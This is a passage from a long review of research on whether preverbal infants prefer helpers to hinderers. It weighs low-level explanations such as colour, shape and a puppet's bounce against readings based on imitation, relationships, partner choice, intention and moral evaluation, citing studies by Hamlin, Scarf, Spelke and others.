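Babies prefer some colours, shapes and movements to others, and some of these preferences could explain why they reach for the helper. Counterbalancing controls for a preference for blue blocks, but not for a preference for the climber's bounce, which in the 2007 hill test came only after the helper's push.

### What babies like to look at

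Infants might be choosing by colour, because the two blocks in the hill test were usually a blue square and a yellow triangle. Skelton and Franklin (2019), in *Infants look longer at colours that adults like*, analysed how long 201 infants of four to six months looked at a pair of identical coloured squares during an eight-second trial. Each infant saw one of 14 colours. On average they looked for 4.2 seconds at a greenish blue and 2.0 seconds at a dark yellow, the colours that 40 adults liked most and least. Most earlier studies also found that babies look longest at blues and least at yellows, though one found the opposite. The yellow that Skelton and Franklin used was darker than a typical yellow, so we can't tell from their result how much babies liked the yellow triangle.

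Babies also respond to how vivid a colour is. Bornstein, Mash and colleagues (2024), in *Visual stimulus structure, visual system neural activity, and visual behavior*, showed 15 six-month-olds two reds of the same hue and brightness, and the babies spent 61 per cent of their looking time on the more vivid one. With green backgrounds, another 25 babies spent 56 or 57 per cent on it. So one block could appeal to babies more than another just because its colour is more vivid.

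Symmetry matters less in the hill test, because an upright square and an upright triangle both have matching left and right halves. But studies of symmetry suggest caution in interpreting how long infants look. According to Bornstein, Mash and colleagues (2023), in *Vertical Symmetry Is Special to Infants*, four-month-olds lose interest sooner in patterns with matching halves than in other patterns, but infants don't prefer to look at them until twelve months. Even then, they may not find them beautiful. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2018), in *The aesthetic preference for symmetry dissociates from early-emerging attention to symmetry*, found that four-year-olds looked longer at symmetrical patterns of dots. But other four-year-olds, when asked which pattern was more beautiful, chose the symmetrical one only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for adults.

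Huang and colleagues say this casts doubt on the common assumption that infants' attention reveals what they value. That is a problem both for anyone who treats three-month-olds' looking as approval and for critics who want to explain infants' reaching by a preference that researchers have measured only through looking.

Liking can also come from exposure. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive basis for the development of aesthetic preference*, had four-year-olds play a game with either symmetrical or asymmetrical patterns. The children who played with symmetrical patterns came to find them more beautiful, but those who played with asymmetrical ones did not. If infants are similar, they might favour whichever block they saw more of. But in the hill test the helping and hindering events alternate, so each baby sees the two blocks almost equally often.

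Newborns look at face-like patterns more than at other patterns, and in *An early sex difference*, a study of infants' interest in toys, 42 of 56 infants looked longer at a doll than at a truck. In *Facial aesthetics*, Samuels, Butterworth and colleagues (1994) showed pairs of photographs of women to 25 infants aged 4 to 15 months, who looked longer at the faces that adults had rated attractive. Making some of the faces perfectly symmetrical by computer made no reliable difference. A preference for attractive faces could matter in a show with human actors, but both blocks in the hill test have the same kind of plastic eyes.

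Adults often, but not always, like curved outlines. In one experiment in *Do observers like curvature or do they dislike angularity?*, people chose the spikiest abstract solid shapes as the most attractive. Even if infants like curves, this would not explain a choice between a square and a triangle, since both have corners.

Movement is harder to dismiss as an explanation. In *Neural selectivity for social interactions in the infant brain*, Mello, Serraille and colleagues (2026) showed infants films of moving human bodies, visible only as points of light at the joints. The 21 ten-month-olds spent less time looking at two bodies moving apart with their backs turned than at either two bodies approaching each other face to face or a single body. The 20 six-month-olds looked equally at all three, but both age groups showed more brain activity in certain regions when the bodies faced each other.

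A liking for face-to-face encounters could partly explain the ball show, in which the helper returns the ball to a puppet that is facing it, while the hinderer takes the ball away. The resulting preference would also disappear in a control with a pair of pliers, since pliers can't face anyone. This liking explains the hill test less well, because both blocks approach the climber. It also doesn't explain why Kanakogi's six-month-olds preferred a cube that stepped into an attack but not one that joined a harmless interaction.

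### What counterbalancing can and cannot do

Suppose 75 per cent of infants prefer the triangle whatever it did, and 16 infants take part. If the triangle is the helper for eight of them, six of those eight will choose the helper. The square is the helper for the other eight, and two of them will choose it. That makes eight helper choices out of 16, or 50 per cent, so the preference for triangles cancels out.

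Now suppose the triangle is the helper for 12 of the 16 infants and the square is the helper for the other four. Nine of the 12 choose the triangle and one of the four chooses the square, so 10 of the 16 (62.5 per cent) choose the helper, though none of them cares about helping. If *t* is the share of infants who prefer the triangle and *h* is the share for whom the triangle is the helper, the expected share of helper choices is *ht* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *t*). When *h* is one half, this share is one half, however strongly infants prefer the triangle.

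Experimenters fix in advance how many babies see each version. If they instead tossed a coin for each of 16 babies, the split would be twelve to four or more uneven about 8 per cent of the time. Babies who drop out can also upset the balance unless the experimenters replace them with others who see the same version.

Fixed likings, such as a preference for triangles, could produce a figure like Hamlin's 83 per cent only if the roles were assigned very unevenly. Even if every baby preferred the triangle, it would have to be the helper for 83 per cent of them.

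Fixed likings can, however, hide a real preference for helpers. Suppose 40 per cent of babies always choose the helper and the other 60 per cent choose by shape. If each shape plays the helper equally often, half of that 60 per cent will pick the helper by chance, so 70 per cent of all the babies will choose it. Likewise, the meta-analysis's 64 per cent could mean that 28 per cent of babies choose the helper because of what it did and 72 per cent choose for some unrelated reason. It could equally mean that every baby slightly prefers helpers. Researchers can't tell which from one choice per baby.

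Researchers can at least check whether infants share a preference for one shape. If 60 per cent of infants choose the triangle whatever it does, and the rest choose the helper, every infant will choose the helper when it is the triangle, but only 40 per cent will when it is the square. Hamlin checked for this difference and did not find it, but groups of about 24 would reveal only a large difference.

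A preference for one side dilutes the result in the same way. Samuels and colleagues gave each baby 24 trials, so they could detect and exclude four infants who kept looking to one side whichever face was there. When a baby reaches only once, the same habit could go unnoticed.

None of this arithmetic applies to features that come with the role, such as the upward push and the bounce.

### Did babies choose the bounce?

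Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, proposed that babies watching the hill show disliked seeing a block collide with the climber and liked seeing the climber bounce. The hinderer was associated only with a collision. The helper was associated with both events, so babies would like it on balance if the bounce made the stronger impression.

This also explains the 2007 results with the neutral block, which neither collided with the climber nor came with a bounce. If babies were responding to collisions and bounces, they should like the helper most, then the neutral block, then the hinderer, and they did. The same explanation covers why babies preferred neither block when the climber was replaced by an inert disc, which never bounced.

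Scarf's group at the University of Otago rebuilt the stage and tested ten-month-olds. In one experiment, the climber stayed still instead of bouncing after the helper had pushed it to the top. Eight babies then chose between this helper and a neutral block, and seven chose the neutral block. If the babies had valued the help, they should have preferred the helper even without the bounce.

In the other experiment, three groups of 16 babies saw both helping and hindering. When the climber bounced only at the top, after the helper's push, 12 babies chose the helper. When it bounced only at the bottom, after the hinderer's push, 12 chose the hinderer. When it bounced in both places, eight chose the helper and eight chose the hinderer. If the usual reading of the 2007 experiment were right, all three groups should have preferred the helper.

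Scarf and colleagues used one-sided tests. On a two-sided test, neither 12 out of 16 nor 7 out of 8 would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence. Moving the bounce from the top to the bottom cut the number of infants choosing the helper from 12 to 4, and a difference that large would occur by chance in only about one in eighty experiments.

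But Hamlin describes the climber as bouncing "as though happy to have achieved his goal", and babies may see it that way too. If so, a climber that bounces at the bottom may seem to have wanted to go there, and the block that knocked it down may seem to have helped it. A climber that bounces in both places seems pleased either way, so babies should have no preference. All three results could therefore come from babies evaluating how the blocks treated the climber. The experiment with the neutral block is harder to explain like this. Babies who saw no sign of pleasure might fail to recognise the help, but they would then have no reason to avoid the helper.

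### Hamlin's reply about the climber's gaze

Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, argued that the babies in the Otago study may not have understood what the climber wanted. The climber's pupils were loose, unlike the fixed ones in the 2007 study, so gravity often made it look down. It also moved at the same high speed in both directions, without appearing to struggle or fall. In its last attempt with the helper, it kept rising between bumps, as if it could manage alone. With the hinderer, it started down before it was touched.

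To test this, Hamlin showed babies of six to eleven months videos from each laboratory. The 20 helper choices out of 24 mentioned earlier came from the 2007 videos, and the 9 out of 24 came from the videos by Scarf's group. The climber bounced at the top in both sets, so if a bounce were enough, both groups of babies should have preferred the helper.

The two sets of videos differ in too many ways to show that the gaze was responsible. Only one version of the Otago videos was available, so the helper in them was always a red triangle and the hinderer always a yellow square. If enough babies liked the yellow square, that could have hidden a real preference for the helper.

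Hamlin therefore filmed two new shows that differed only in the climber's gaze and in whether it bounced after the last push. The climber struggled and fell in the same way in both. In one, it looked uphill but did not bounce, and 19 of 25 babies chose the helper. In the other, it bounced at the top but its pupils were loose, and 12 of 25 chose the helper.

| Laboratory and display | Climber's pupils | Where it bounced | Babies choosing the helper |
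|---|---|---|---|
| Otago, live show | Loose | Top | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Otago, live show | Loose | Bottom | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Otago, live show | Loose | Top and bottom | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Vancouver, 2007 videos | Uphill | Top | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Vancouver, Otago videos | Loose | Top | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| Vancouver, new videos | Uphill | Nowhere | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Vancouver, new videos | Loose | Top | 12 of 25 (48%) |

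Hamlin concluded that the climber's bounce was neither necessary nor sufficient for infants to prefer the helper. In Vancouver, 39 of 49 infants chose the helper when the climber looked uphill, and 21 of 49 did when its pupils were loose.

There is good evidence that the bounce alone does not lead babies to choose the helper. Across the two laboratories, three groups saw a climber with loose pupils bounce at the top, and 33 of the 65 babies chose the helper, about half. The evidence that the gaze matters is weaker. Hamlin's test for the difference between the new shows gave a p-value of 0.04, but an exact test, which is more cautious with small groups, gives 0.08. Babies also watched the helping for longer in the show with the uphill gaze. Hamlin doubts that this explains their choices, because babies who watched longer were no more likely to choose the helper.

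It is also unclear why the Otago babies followed the bounce. Hamlin suggests that they relied on it because the climber's goal was obscure. But the goal was just as obscure to the Vancouver babies who watched the Otago videos, and only 9 of 24 of them followed the bounce, compared with 12 of 16 in Otago. Chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in a hundred. The bounce may have been less exciting on a television screen than in the live show the Otago babies saw, where the climber rattled against the stage as it bounced. The Vancouver babies also covered a wider range of ages.

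The claim that babies prefer the helper even without a bounce is based on Hamlin's study, in which 19 of 25 babies chose the helper. The show in ManyBabies 4 had no bounce either, and its 302 babies showed no preference. Scarf's account predicts that result, but ManyBabies 4 had no version with a bounce, so it can't show that a bounce would have produced a preference. It does make Hamlin's group of 25 look like weak evidence that babies prefer the helper without one.

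Neither laboratory tested the combination that would best separate the two accounts, a climber that looks uphill and bounces at the bottom. If babies chose the helper, they would be responding to the climber's goal rather than the bounce. If they chose the hinderer, the result would support Scarf's account, and Hamlin's objection about gaze could not explain it.

Scarf and colleagues also suspect that striking sights explain the box and ball shows, but they did not test this. They had set out to meet the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's demand that anyone who explains infants' behaviour by sensory processes provide evidence for those processes, but they did so only for the hill show.

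### The trouble with eyes

Eyes help babies to see a wooden block in these shows as an agent and to work out what it wants, but they are not strictly necessary. Babies in their first year also treat an object that moves by itself as an agent, and the twelve-month-olds in the 2003 animation study distinguished between the climber's approaches even though the shapes had no faces.

Eyes also attract attention for other reasons. Infants tend to look at the eyes in a face more than at the mouth. Psychologists have observed since the late 1950s that infants prefer to look at patterns with more contour, as Bornstein and colleagues recount in their paper on vivid colours. So large plastic eyes with black pupils on white would attract even a baby who did not recognise them as eyes.

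Since the helper and the hinderer both have eyes, an attraction to eyes can't explain why babies prefer one of them. But it may explain why they prefer neither in the control, where the disc has no eyes. This disc is duller to watch, and a bored baby may not notice which block pushed it up. That baby would choose at random even if it strongly disliked hinderers. Kanakogi's control, in which balls interacted harmlessly, is more convincing because it shows that babies needed more than something lively to watch to form a preference.

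Hamlin's climber with loose pupils is a better control than the disc for the same reason. It has eyes, moves by itself, struggles and bounces, and the blocks push it up and down as usual. It lacks only a steady gaze towards the top. Babies who watched this version showed no preference, so neither eyes nor bouncing can be enough to produce one.

The climber's steady gaze could still affect babies' choices for reasons unrelated to goals. When the climber looked uphill, babies favoured the helper, although the climber was facing the hinderer, which comes down from the top, and had its back to the helper. If the babies liked figures that face each other, as Mello's ten-month-olds seemed to, they should have favoured the hinderer. A simpler possibility is that babies enjoy seeing something move in the direction it is looking, as the climber does when the helper pushes it. Hamlin's experiments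 don't rule this out, because a push towards the goal was always a push in the direction of the gaze.

Hamlin suggested testing characters with no eyes, some of which move as if they want to reach the top and some of which don't. If babies still preferred the helper only when the character moved as if it had that goal, gaze direction could not explain their preference.

### Are wooden blocks too simple?

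The results depend so much on the pupils of a wooden disc that one might doubt whether these shows reveal anything about how babies see people. In *Simplicity and validity in infant research* (2022), Kominsky, Lucca and colleagues, including Hamlin and Frank, argue that simple displays give experimenters more control than natural events do and therefore allow more precise conclusions. They accept that worries about simple displays have some basis, and they describe a trade-off between measuring one thing cleanly and resembling everyday life. But they conclude that nobody should dismiss results merely because the display is artificial.

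The dispute over the bounce supports the use of simple displays. Scarf's group could see that the bounce went with the helper, move it to the bottom of the hill and test whether infants' choices changed. In a film of an adult helping a child, the helper might also have smiled, spoken gently and moved more slowly than the hinderer, and an experimenter would struggle to vary each of these alone. *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*, which describes an experiment with moving shapes, gives the same reason for avoiding natural scenes: they contain extra information that can distract infants or become a confound.

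In simple displays, though, the whole story may depend on a few cues. Adults recognise that someone is struggling from the face, the voice and the situation, but a baby watching the hill show has to infer it from the climber's speed and the direction of its pupils. A baby who misses these cues may show no preference, even if it likes helpers.

Rakoczy (2022) distinguishes between two reasons for using puppets. Sometimes researchers have no alternative, and sometimes they could use real people but assume that puppets make no difference, an assumption they should check. Experiments on helpers fall between these cases, because real people can hand back a ball, but nobody could get two actors to behave identically in every respect except the helping.

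Babies may also understand a puppet show without thinking that the puppets are real agents. In *Puppets as symbols in early development*, Revencu and Csibra (2024) reviewed the arguments on both sides and concluded that symbolic displays do not by themselves prevent researchers from generalising to real life. They think the more important question is how infants interpret such displays. A baby might take the climber for a living thing, or might take it to represent one, as adults do when watching a cartoon. In either case, the baby could prefer the helper because it helped, which would not be possible if the baby saw only coloured blocks bumping into each other.

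### What a better control would look like

A better control would change only whether each push moves the character toward its goal. This is difficult with a hill, because the climber has to struggle against gravity, which pulls only downward. On a flat stage, a traveller with fixed pupils could try to reach a door on the left for half of the babies and a door on the right for the other half. One block would push it left and the other would push it right, so the same push would help in one version and hinder in the other. A preference for upward movement could not affect the babies' choices.

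To deal with the bounce, the experimenters could move it from the traveller to an eyeless ball in the corner of the stage that has no part in the story. The ball would bounce and rattle after the helping push for some babies and after the hindering push for others. Since the traveller never bounces, babies could not take the bounce as a sign that the traveller was pleased. If babies like whichever block is paired with the bounce, those who see the ball bounce after the hindering push should choose the hinderer. If they care how the blocks treat the traveller, they should choose the helper in both versions.

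Researchers would need about a hundred babies in each group to have a good chance of detecting a preference as weak as 64 per cent; Scarf had 16. They should also show the events live to some babies and on video to others, since this is one of the few known differences between Otago and Vancouver.

The helper and the hinderer would still approach the traveller from different directions. The helper has to come from behind to push it towards its door, while the hinderer has to meet it face to face. Experimenters could avoid this by having the helper open the door and the hinderer shut it, but then a baby who likes seeing doors open would prefer the helper. Helping and hindering are different physical events, so some difference will always remain. The solution is to use several shows whose remaining differences have nothing in common, and to test enough babies on each to find out whether the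 preference appears in all of them.

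## Do infants judge intentions, or only side with a friendly agent?

Even if babies are responding to how one figure treats another, and not to its shape or the climber's bounce, they may be doing something simpler than judging conduct. A baby might reach for the helper because the helper copies the climber, seems to be the climber's friend, or looks like a useful ally. Psychologists have defended all three explanations. Several experiments bear on whether one of these explanations or moral evaluation is correct, but none can settle the question alone.

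### Copying, caring and choosing an ally

In *What Babies Know* (2022), Spelke argues that babies start life with one mental system for agents, who pursue goals, and another for social beings, who engage with each other. Babies can't combine the two until they begin to learn language, at about ten months. A six-month-old can therefore see that the climber wants to reach the top, and that two figures are engaged with each other, but can't yet grasp that one figure wants *the other* to reach the top. Spelke explains the preference for helpers by imitation. The helper moves up the hill, as the climber was trying to do, while the hinderer moves down. Babies take copying as a sign of engagement, and Powell and Spelke found in 2018 that they prefer figures that imitate others to figures that don't.

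On this reading, the preference has no moral content. Powell has since argued that a figure that copies another has adopted the other's goal. If babies see imitation that way, even preferring imitators involves some understanding of helping.

The evidence against the imitation reading is decent but limited at the ages that matter most. In Hamlin and colleagues' 2007 study, the neutral block moved along the same path as the helper and so copied the climber just as well, yet most babies preferred the helper. In *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, Woo and Spelke (2023) led eight-month-olds to think that a puppet wanted either to open a particular box or to get a particular toy. One character then helped with that goal and another with the alternative. The babies preferred the character that helped with the puppet's real goal, even when it copied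 the puppet less closely. Some of the best evidence against the imitation reading therefore comes from Spelke's own laboratory.

Copying may matter because it suggests a bond. In *Infants Infer Social Relationships Between Individuals Who Engage in Imitative Social Interactions*, twelve-month-olds saw one character imitate a partner and another not imitate it. When the partner became distressed, the infants looked first and longer at the imitator, as if expecting it to respond. They showed no such expectation when a newcomer became distressed.

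Ashley Thomas argues in *Cognitive representations of social relationships and their developmental origins* (2026) that relationships are central to how infants understand the social world. On this view, a baby who sees the helper push the climber to the top learns that the helper cares about the climber, which is different from learning that the helper is kind. Among the thirty published commentaries on the article, one group of critics replied that infants also expect people to avoid harm, support their own group, share fairly and return favours, and that infants have expectations about authority. Others argued that knowledge of relationships is not innate and that infants build it gradually through their own interactions.

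On the partner-choice reading, babies are looking for allies. *Social evaluation and imitation of prosocial and antisocial agents* argues that someone who helps one individual will probably help again, so a baby can learn whom to approach by watching. Medical Xpress (2011) reports that Hamlin similarly linked the findings to how humans choose social alliances, which Hamlin described as rooted in self-preservation.

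### Whom will the helper help next?

The relationship reading predicts that infants will expect a helper to keep helping the same individual, but not necessarily anyone else. Pepe, Woo and colleagues, including Thomas and Powell, tested this in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026). They ran four preregistered experiments over video calls, each with 52 infants aged fourteen and fifteen months.

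In the first experiment, a yellow ball struggled to push a boulder up a hill. One character helped it and another pushed it back down. In a new scene, a wall blocked the ball's way to a platform, and either the helper or the hinderer moved the wall aside. Infants looked for 20.9 seconds on average when the hinderer moved it and 17.2 seconds when the helper did, so they seem to have expected the helper to move it.

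The second experiment was the same except that a lavender cone, new to the infants, needed the wall moved. The infants looked about equally long whichever character moved it (19.6 seconds for the helper and 19.4 for the hinderer). The results of the two experiments differed reliably. If the infants had decided that the helper was kind, they should have expected it to help the cone too.

The third experiment went against the simplest version of the relationship reading. The helper could help either the original character or a newcomer, and infants looked equally long whichever it chose. Pepe and colleagues suggest that the infants may have wanted to find out whom the helper cared about more, and they designed the fourth experiment to test whether infants track this. A helper assisted character A when A was alone, chose to help B over A, and chose to help C over B, three times each. Infants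 then looked longer when the helper chose A over C (8.7 seconds) than when it chose C over A (7.4 seconds). Pepe and colleagues conclude that infants had placed the three characters on a single scale of how much the helper cared about them.

A simpler rule would produce the same result. The helper had passed over A three times and had never passed over C, so an infant who remembered only that would also expect the helper to favour C. Testing infants on two characters from the middle of a longer series would distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the infants were predicting whom a particular helper would favour, which they couldn't do from a general idea that the helper was kind.

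The relationship reading conflicts with only part of the moral one, because a baby can like the helper for what it did to the climber without concluding anything about its character. The infants didn't expect the helper to help the cone, which is a bigger problem for the partner-choice explanation. If they don't expect it to help a stranger, they have no obvious reason to expect its help themselves.

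The second experiment is only one null result, and its design may explain it. The infants had seen the helper assist a single individual, which is weak evidence of general kindness. Pepe and colleagues propose showing infants a helper that assists many different characters. Other studies suggest that infants do carry expectations over to new recipients, for example by no longer expecting a hinderer to share fairly. Pepe and colleagues reply that those infants didn't expect the hinderer to be *unfair* either, and may have doubted that someone so hostile would be in charge of sharing things out.

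### Trying and failing

In these shows, a character's intention usually matches the result of its action, so babies who prefer helpers may only prefer good results. To separate the two, Hamlin (2013), in *Failed attempts to help and harm*, showed five- and eight-month-olds versions of the box show in which some characters failed. The failed helper tried to open the lid but couldn't, and the puppet went without its toy. The failed hinderer tried to keep the lid shut, but the puppet got the toy anyway.

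According to *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, eight-month-olds preferred the character that meant well in every pairing where intentions differed. They chose a failed helper over a successful hinderer, although the puppet didn't get its toy in either case, and over a failed hinderer, although only the hinderer's puppet got the toy. When both characters had the same intention and only one succeeded, the infants had no preference. Five-month-olds preferred a successful helper to a successful hinderer but didn't distinguish the characters in any pairing that included a failure.

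A liking for opening lids can't explain the eight-month-olds' choices. But the failed helper still tries to do what the puppet was trying to do, and the failed hinderer works against it, so a preference for imitators predicts the same choices. So do explanations based on relationships and partner choice, because someone who tries to help you is probably your friend and may be a useful partner. The experiment is good evidence for social evaluation but doesn't show which kind.

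The evidence that infants judge intentions is also shaky. Salvadori and colleagues could not reproduce even the preference for a successful helper in the box show. In a study by Lee and colleagues, twelve-month-olds didn't seem to use intention when predicting what the climber would do. They expected it to approach a figure that had successfully helped it, but not one that had tried and failed. Predicting another's choice is harder than forming a preference, though, so infants could still use intention in their own preferences.

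An even harder test is whether infants take a character's beliefs into account. In three experiments, Woo and Spelke (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, found that fifteen-month-olds judged characters by what they meant to do, even when a false belief led them to do something else. Chuey, Asaba, Bridgers and colleagues (2021), in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, report that 46 toddlers took part in person and 48 online. Woo and Spelke have also found that eight-month-olds judge characters by their intentions, though Spelke holds that babies that age can't yet understand that one figure is trying to help another.

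### Accidents

Hamlin's laboratory studied accidents in *Social evaluation of intentional, truly accidental, and negligently accidental helpers and harmers* (Woo, Steckler and colleagues, 2017), using a puppet show about a tiger interested in a toy moose. For half of the ten-month-olds, the moose sat on top of a tall shelf, out of the tiger's reach, so knocking the shelf over helped the tiger. For the other half, the tiger had just managed to put the moose up there, so knocking the shelf over undid its work.

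One dog puppet watched the tiger's efforts and then pushed the shelf over. A second dog was offstage during those efforts, came back to fetch a rubber duck and clumsily knocked the shelf over on the way. This was a true accident, because the dog didn't know what the tiger wanted. A third dog knocked the shelf over just as clumsily but had stayed onstage and watched, so it could have foreseen the effect. The researchers call this accident negligent. Each of the three experiments compared two of these dogs and tested 64 babies.

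| Choice offered | Chose the more deliberate dog after help | Chose the more deliberate dog after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate push or true accident | 22 of 32 (0.050) | 9 of 32 (0.020) |
| Deliberate push or negligent accident | 17 of 32 (0.86) | 12 of 32 (0.22) |
| Negligent accident or true accident | 20 of 32 (0.22) | 9 of 32 (0.020) |

*The figures in brackets are two-sided probabilities of a split at least that uneven if babies chose at random.*

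Babies preferred the dog that helped on purpose to the one that helped by accident, but they preferred the accidental harmer to the deliberate one. Across all three experiments, 59 of 96 babies chose the more deliberate dog when the dogs had helped, and 30 of 96 chose it when they had done harm. A difference that large would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand times.

Because the preference reverses, a liking for one way of knocking over shelves can't explain it. Imitation can't explain it either, since neither dog copied the tiger. The preference also can't be due to the deliberate dog being onstage longer and seeming more engaged with the tiger, because babies should then have preferred that dog after harm as well.

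The evidence that babies recognise negligence is weaker. They distinguished deliberate harm from a true accident but not from a negligent one, which might mean that they see negligence as partly deliberate. But 23 of 32 babies chose the accidental harmer in the first case and 20 of 32 in the second, and a difference of three babies could easily be due to chance. Only the last comparison tests negligence directly, and there babies avoided the negligent harmer but did not reliably favour the negligent helper. Adults show a similar asymmetry, but the researchers allow that the one in babies may be a fluke.

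The first experiment kept 64 babies and left out 47, some of whom had been upset by the noise of the falling shelf. The researchers left another 28 out of the second experiment because building work had changed the laboratory, and they had found that babies in all their studies behaved differently in the new space. Those 28 showed the same pattern as the others. That is reassuring about this experiment, but less so about the method if a change of room can alter what babies do.

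*Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* describes another experiment, which tested whether infants consider what a helper knows. A puppet repeatedly chose one of two toys and then lost access to both. One character lifted a door that let the puppet reach its favourite toy, and another lifted a door that let it reach the other toy. Ten-month-olds strongly preferred the first character, but not if both characters had been offstage while the puppet was choosing. Both characters made the same movement, so imitation is an unlikely explanation here too.

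Hamlin recognises that partner choice easily explains why infants respond to intentions, and argues that babies need to read mental states because these predict who will cooperate in future. In *Intention-Mediated Selective Helping in Infancy*, infants preferred to help a person who had meant to give them a toy, even if the attempt failed. These infants responded to intentions even though they had a personal stake in the outcome. Attention to intentions therefore can't show whether an infant's preference is moral or self-interested.

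Many studies find that children under four condemn accidental harm, as if only the result counted. *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*, by Margoni and Surian, discusses why infants seem to do better than preschoolers. The 2017 team suggests that the stories in those studies often involve carelessness, which children may be right to blame, and that answering questions takes more self-control than reaching for a puppet. Another possibility is that preschoolers who say an act was wrong are doing something that babies don't do at all.

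### Hindering a hinderer

If babies simply like helping, they should like it no matter who is helped. In *How infants and toddlers react to antisocial others*, Hamlin, Wynn and colleagues (2011) first showed babies an elephant puppet that helped or hindered in the box show. The elephant then dropped a ball, and one moose gave it back while another took it away. Five-month-olds preferred the moose that gave the ball back, whatever the elephant had done. Eight-month-olds preferred that moose if the elephant had helped, but preferred the one that took the ball if the elephant had hindered.

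Hamlin offered two explanations in 2013 for why babies prefer a character that punishes a hinderer. Babies may think the hinderer deserves to lose its ball, or they may dislike the hinderer and so like anyone who opposes it. Hamlin leaned towards the second. An outside scientist quoted in National Geographic's *Infants prefer a nasty moose if it punishes an unhelpful elephant* drew a stronger conclusion, that toddlers "already have more or less adult moral understanding".

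Results for the younger infants conflict. The 2011 study found that five-month-olds ignored what the elephant had done, whereas Hamlin later reported the more selective preference in infants of about the same age. Either this preference appears at around five months and shows up only in some procedures, or one of the results is wrong.

*Infants Distinguish Antisocial Actions Directed towards Fair and Unfair Agents* adds some separate evidence from looking times. Infants looked longer when a character acted badly towards someone who had shared unfairly than towards someone who had shared fairly. The researchers interpret the longer looking as a preference for events that fit together, but acknowledge that infants may just watch unpleasant characters more closely. Neither explanation requires infants to have a belief about what anyone deserves.

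### Green beans and crackers

Studies of similarity help to show whether infants judge what someone deserves or side against those they dislike, because nobody deserves to suffer for liking a different food. In *Not Like Me = Bad*, Hamlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2013) let infants of nine and fourteen months choose between graham crackers and green beans. A rabbit puppet then showed either the same preference as the infant or the opposite one. When the rabbit dropped its ball, one dog returned it and another ran off with it.

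When a rabbit shared their taste in food, all eight fourteen-month-olds and twelve of sixteen nine-month-olds chose the dog that helped it. When the rabbit had the opposite taste, all eight fourteen-month-olds and thirteen of sixteen nine-month-olds chose the dog that harmed it. It didn't matter whether the infant preferred beans or crackers.

A second experiment paired each dog with a neutral one. Among fourteen-month-olds who saw the dissimilar rabbit, fifteen of sixteen preferred the harmer to the neutral dog, and thirteen of sixteen preferred the neutral dog to the helper. So they seem to have liked the harmer and disliked the helper. The nine-month-olds showed no reliable preferences in this experiment, so the result at that age is less certain.

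This finding is the hardest to reconcile with the view that infants judge conduct. The infants' preference reversed completely over a choice of snack. A weaker liking for those who help outsiders would have been compatible with a moral sense, since adults are partial too. But the dogs did the same things in both conditions, so the infants weren't responding to the rightness of returning a ball.

The same mechanism, siding, could explain why the eight-month-olds liked the moose that robbed the hinderer. If a baby forms an attitude towards the recipient and then likes whoever shares that attitude, it will favour those who help a character it likes and those who harm a character it dislikes. In the hill test, babies have no reason to dislike the climber and may feel for it as it struggles, so they would side with the helper.

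Siding with the climber would also explain why babies like the helper, which the relationship reading alone does not. A baby who knows that the helper cares about the climber has no reason to like the helper unless the baby cares about the climber too.

### The one who needs it more

Toddlers' sensitivity to need is harder to explain as siding with a friendly agent. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (Woo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 94 sixteen-month-olds watched animations of two characters trying to push boulders uphill. In the first experiment, one hill was steep and the other shallow. One helper helped the character on the steep hill, and another helped the character on the shallow hill, who could have managed alone. Fifteen of twenty toddlers reached for the helper from the steep hill (p = 0.04).

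The toddlers might have looked longer at the helper on the steep hill because its strength impressed them. The researchers checked this with 40 new toddlers over video calls. Half saw the helping again, and they looked at the helper on the steep hill for 13.8 seconds and at the other helper for 10.7. The other half saw two pushers move boulders up the same slopes while the characters on the hills never tried to climb, so there was nobody to help. These toddlers looked at the two pushers for about the same time.

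In the last experiment, 32 toddlers saw hills of equal slope, but one character had earlier shown itself stronger than the other by pushing a bigger boulder. The toddlers looked longer at the helper that aided the weaker character (14.2 seconds against 10.5). The preference appeared in three groups, with two measures and two ways of showing need, and the researchers preregistered the last two experiments. It is better supported than most findings in this field, though one team tested all three groups.

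Both helpers joined in somebody's effort, so imitation doesn't explain the result. Taking sides could explain it only if toddlers feel more sympathy for the character that struggles more. Relationships could explain it if toddlers take the harder help as a sign of deeper care. Partner choice could also explain it, since a toddler is usually the weaker party and benefits from knowing who helps the weak.

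The toddlers did not look longer at either kind of helping, so they don't seem to have expected helpers to go to the one in greater need. They still liked the helper that did so, which suggests that they were evaluating it and not just comfortable with events that matched their expectations.

### When a helper slips up

All these characters behave consistently, but anyone who judges character or chooses allies in real life has to cope with people who don't. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin tested 141 eleven-month-olds with the ball show. The first 24, who saw one rabbit always help and another always hinder, preferred the helper.

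The next 48 infants saw one rabbit change its behavior on the last of its five turns. For half of them, it returned the ball four times and then took it once, while the other rabbit took the ball every time. For the other half, it took the ball four times and then returned it once, while the other rabbit returned it every time. In both cases one rabbit was plainly nicer overall. Each rabbit performed all its acts in a row to make things easier for the infants.

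Whether infants looked reliably longer at the nicer rabbit depended on the analysis. In the planned analysis they did, looking at it for 12.0 seconds and at the other for 9.6. But the nicer rabbit's average share of each infant's looking time was 54 per cent, which was not reliably above half, and only 27 of the 48 infants looked longer at it. The infants also did not look reliably longer when the rabbit changed its behaviour, so they may not have noticed the change.

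In the last experiment, with 69 infants, the one inconsistent act out of five came first. Infants spent 52 per cent of their looking time on the nicer rabbit, and 35 of the 69 looked longer at it. The plausible range for the share of looking time is 47 to 57 per cent, which excludes the 61 per cent that consistent helpers had received. The single inconsistent act weakened or removed the preference.

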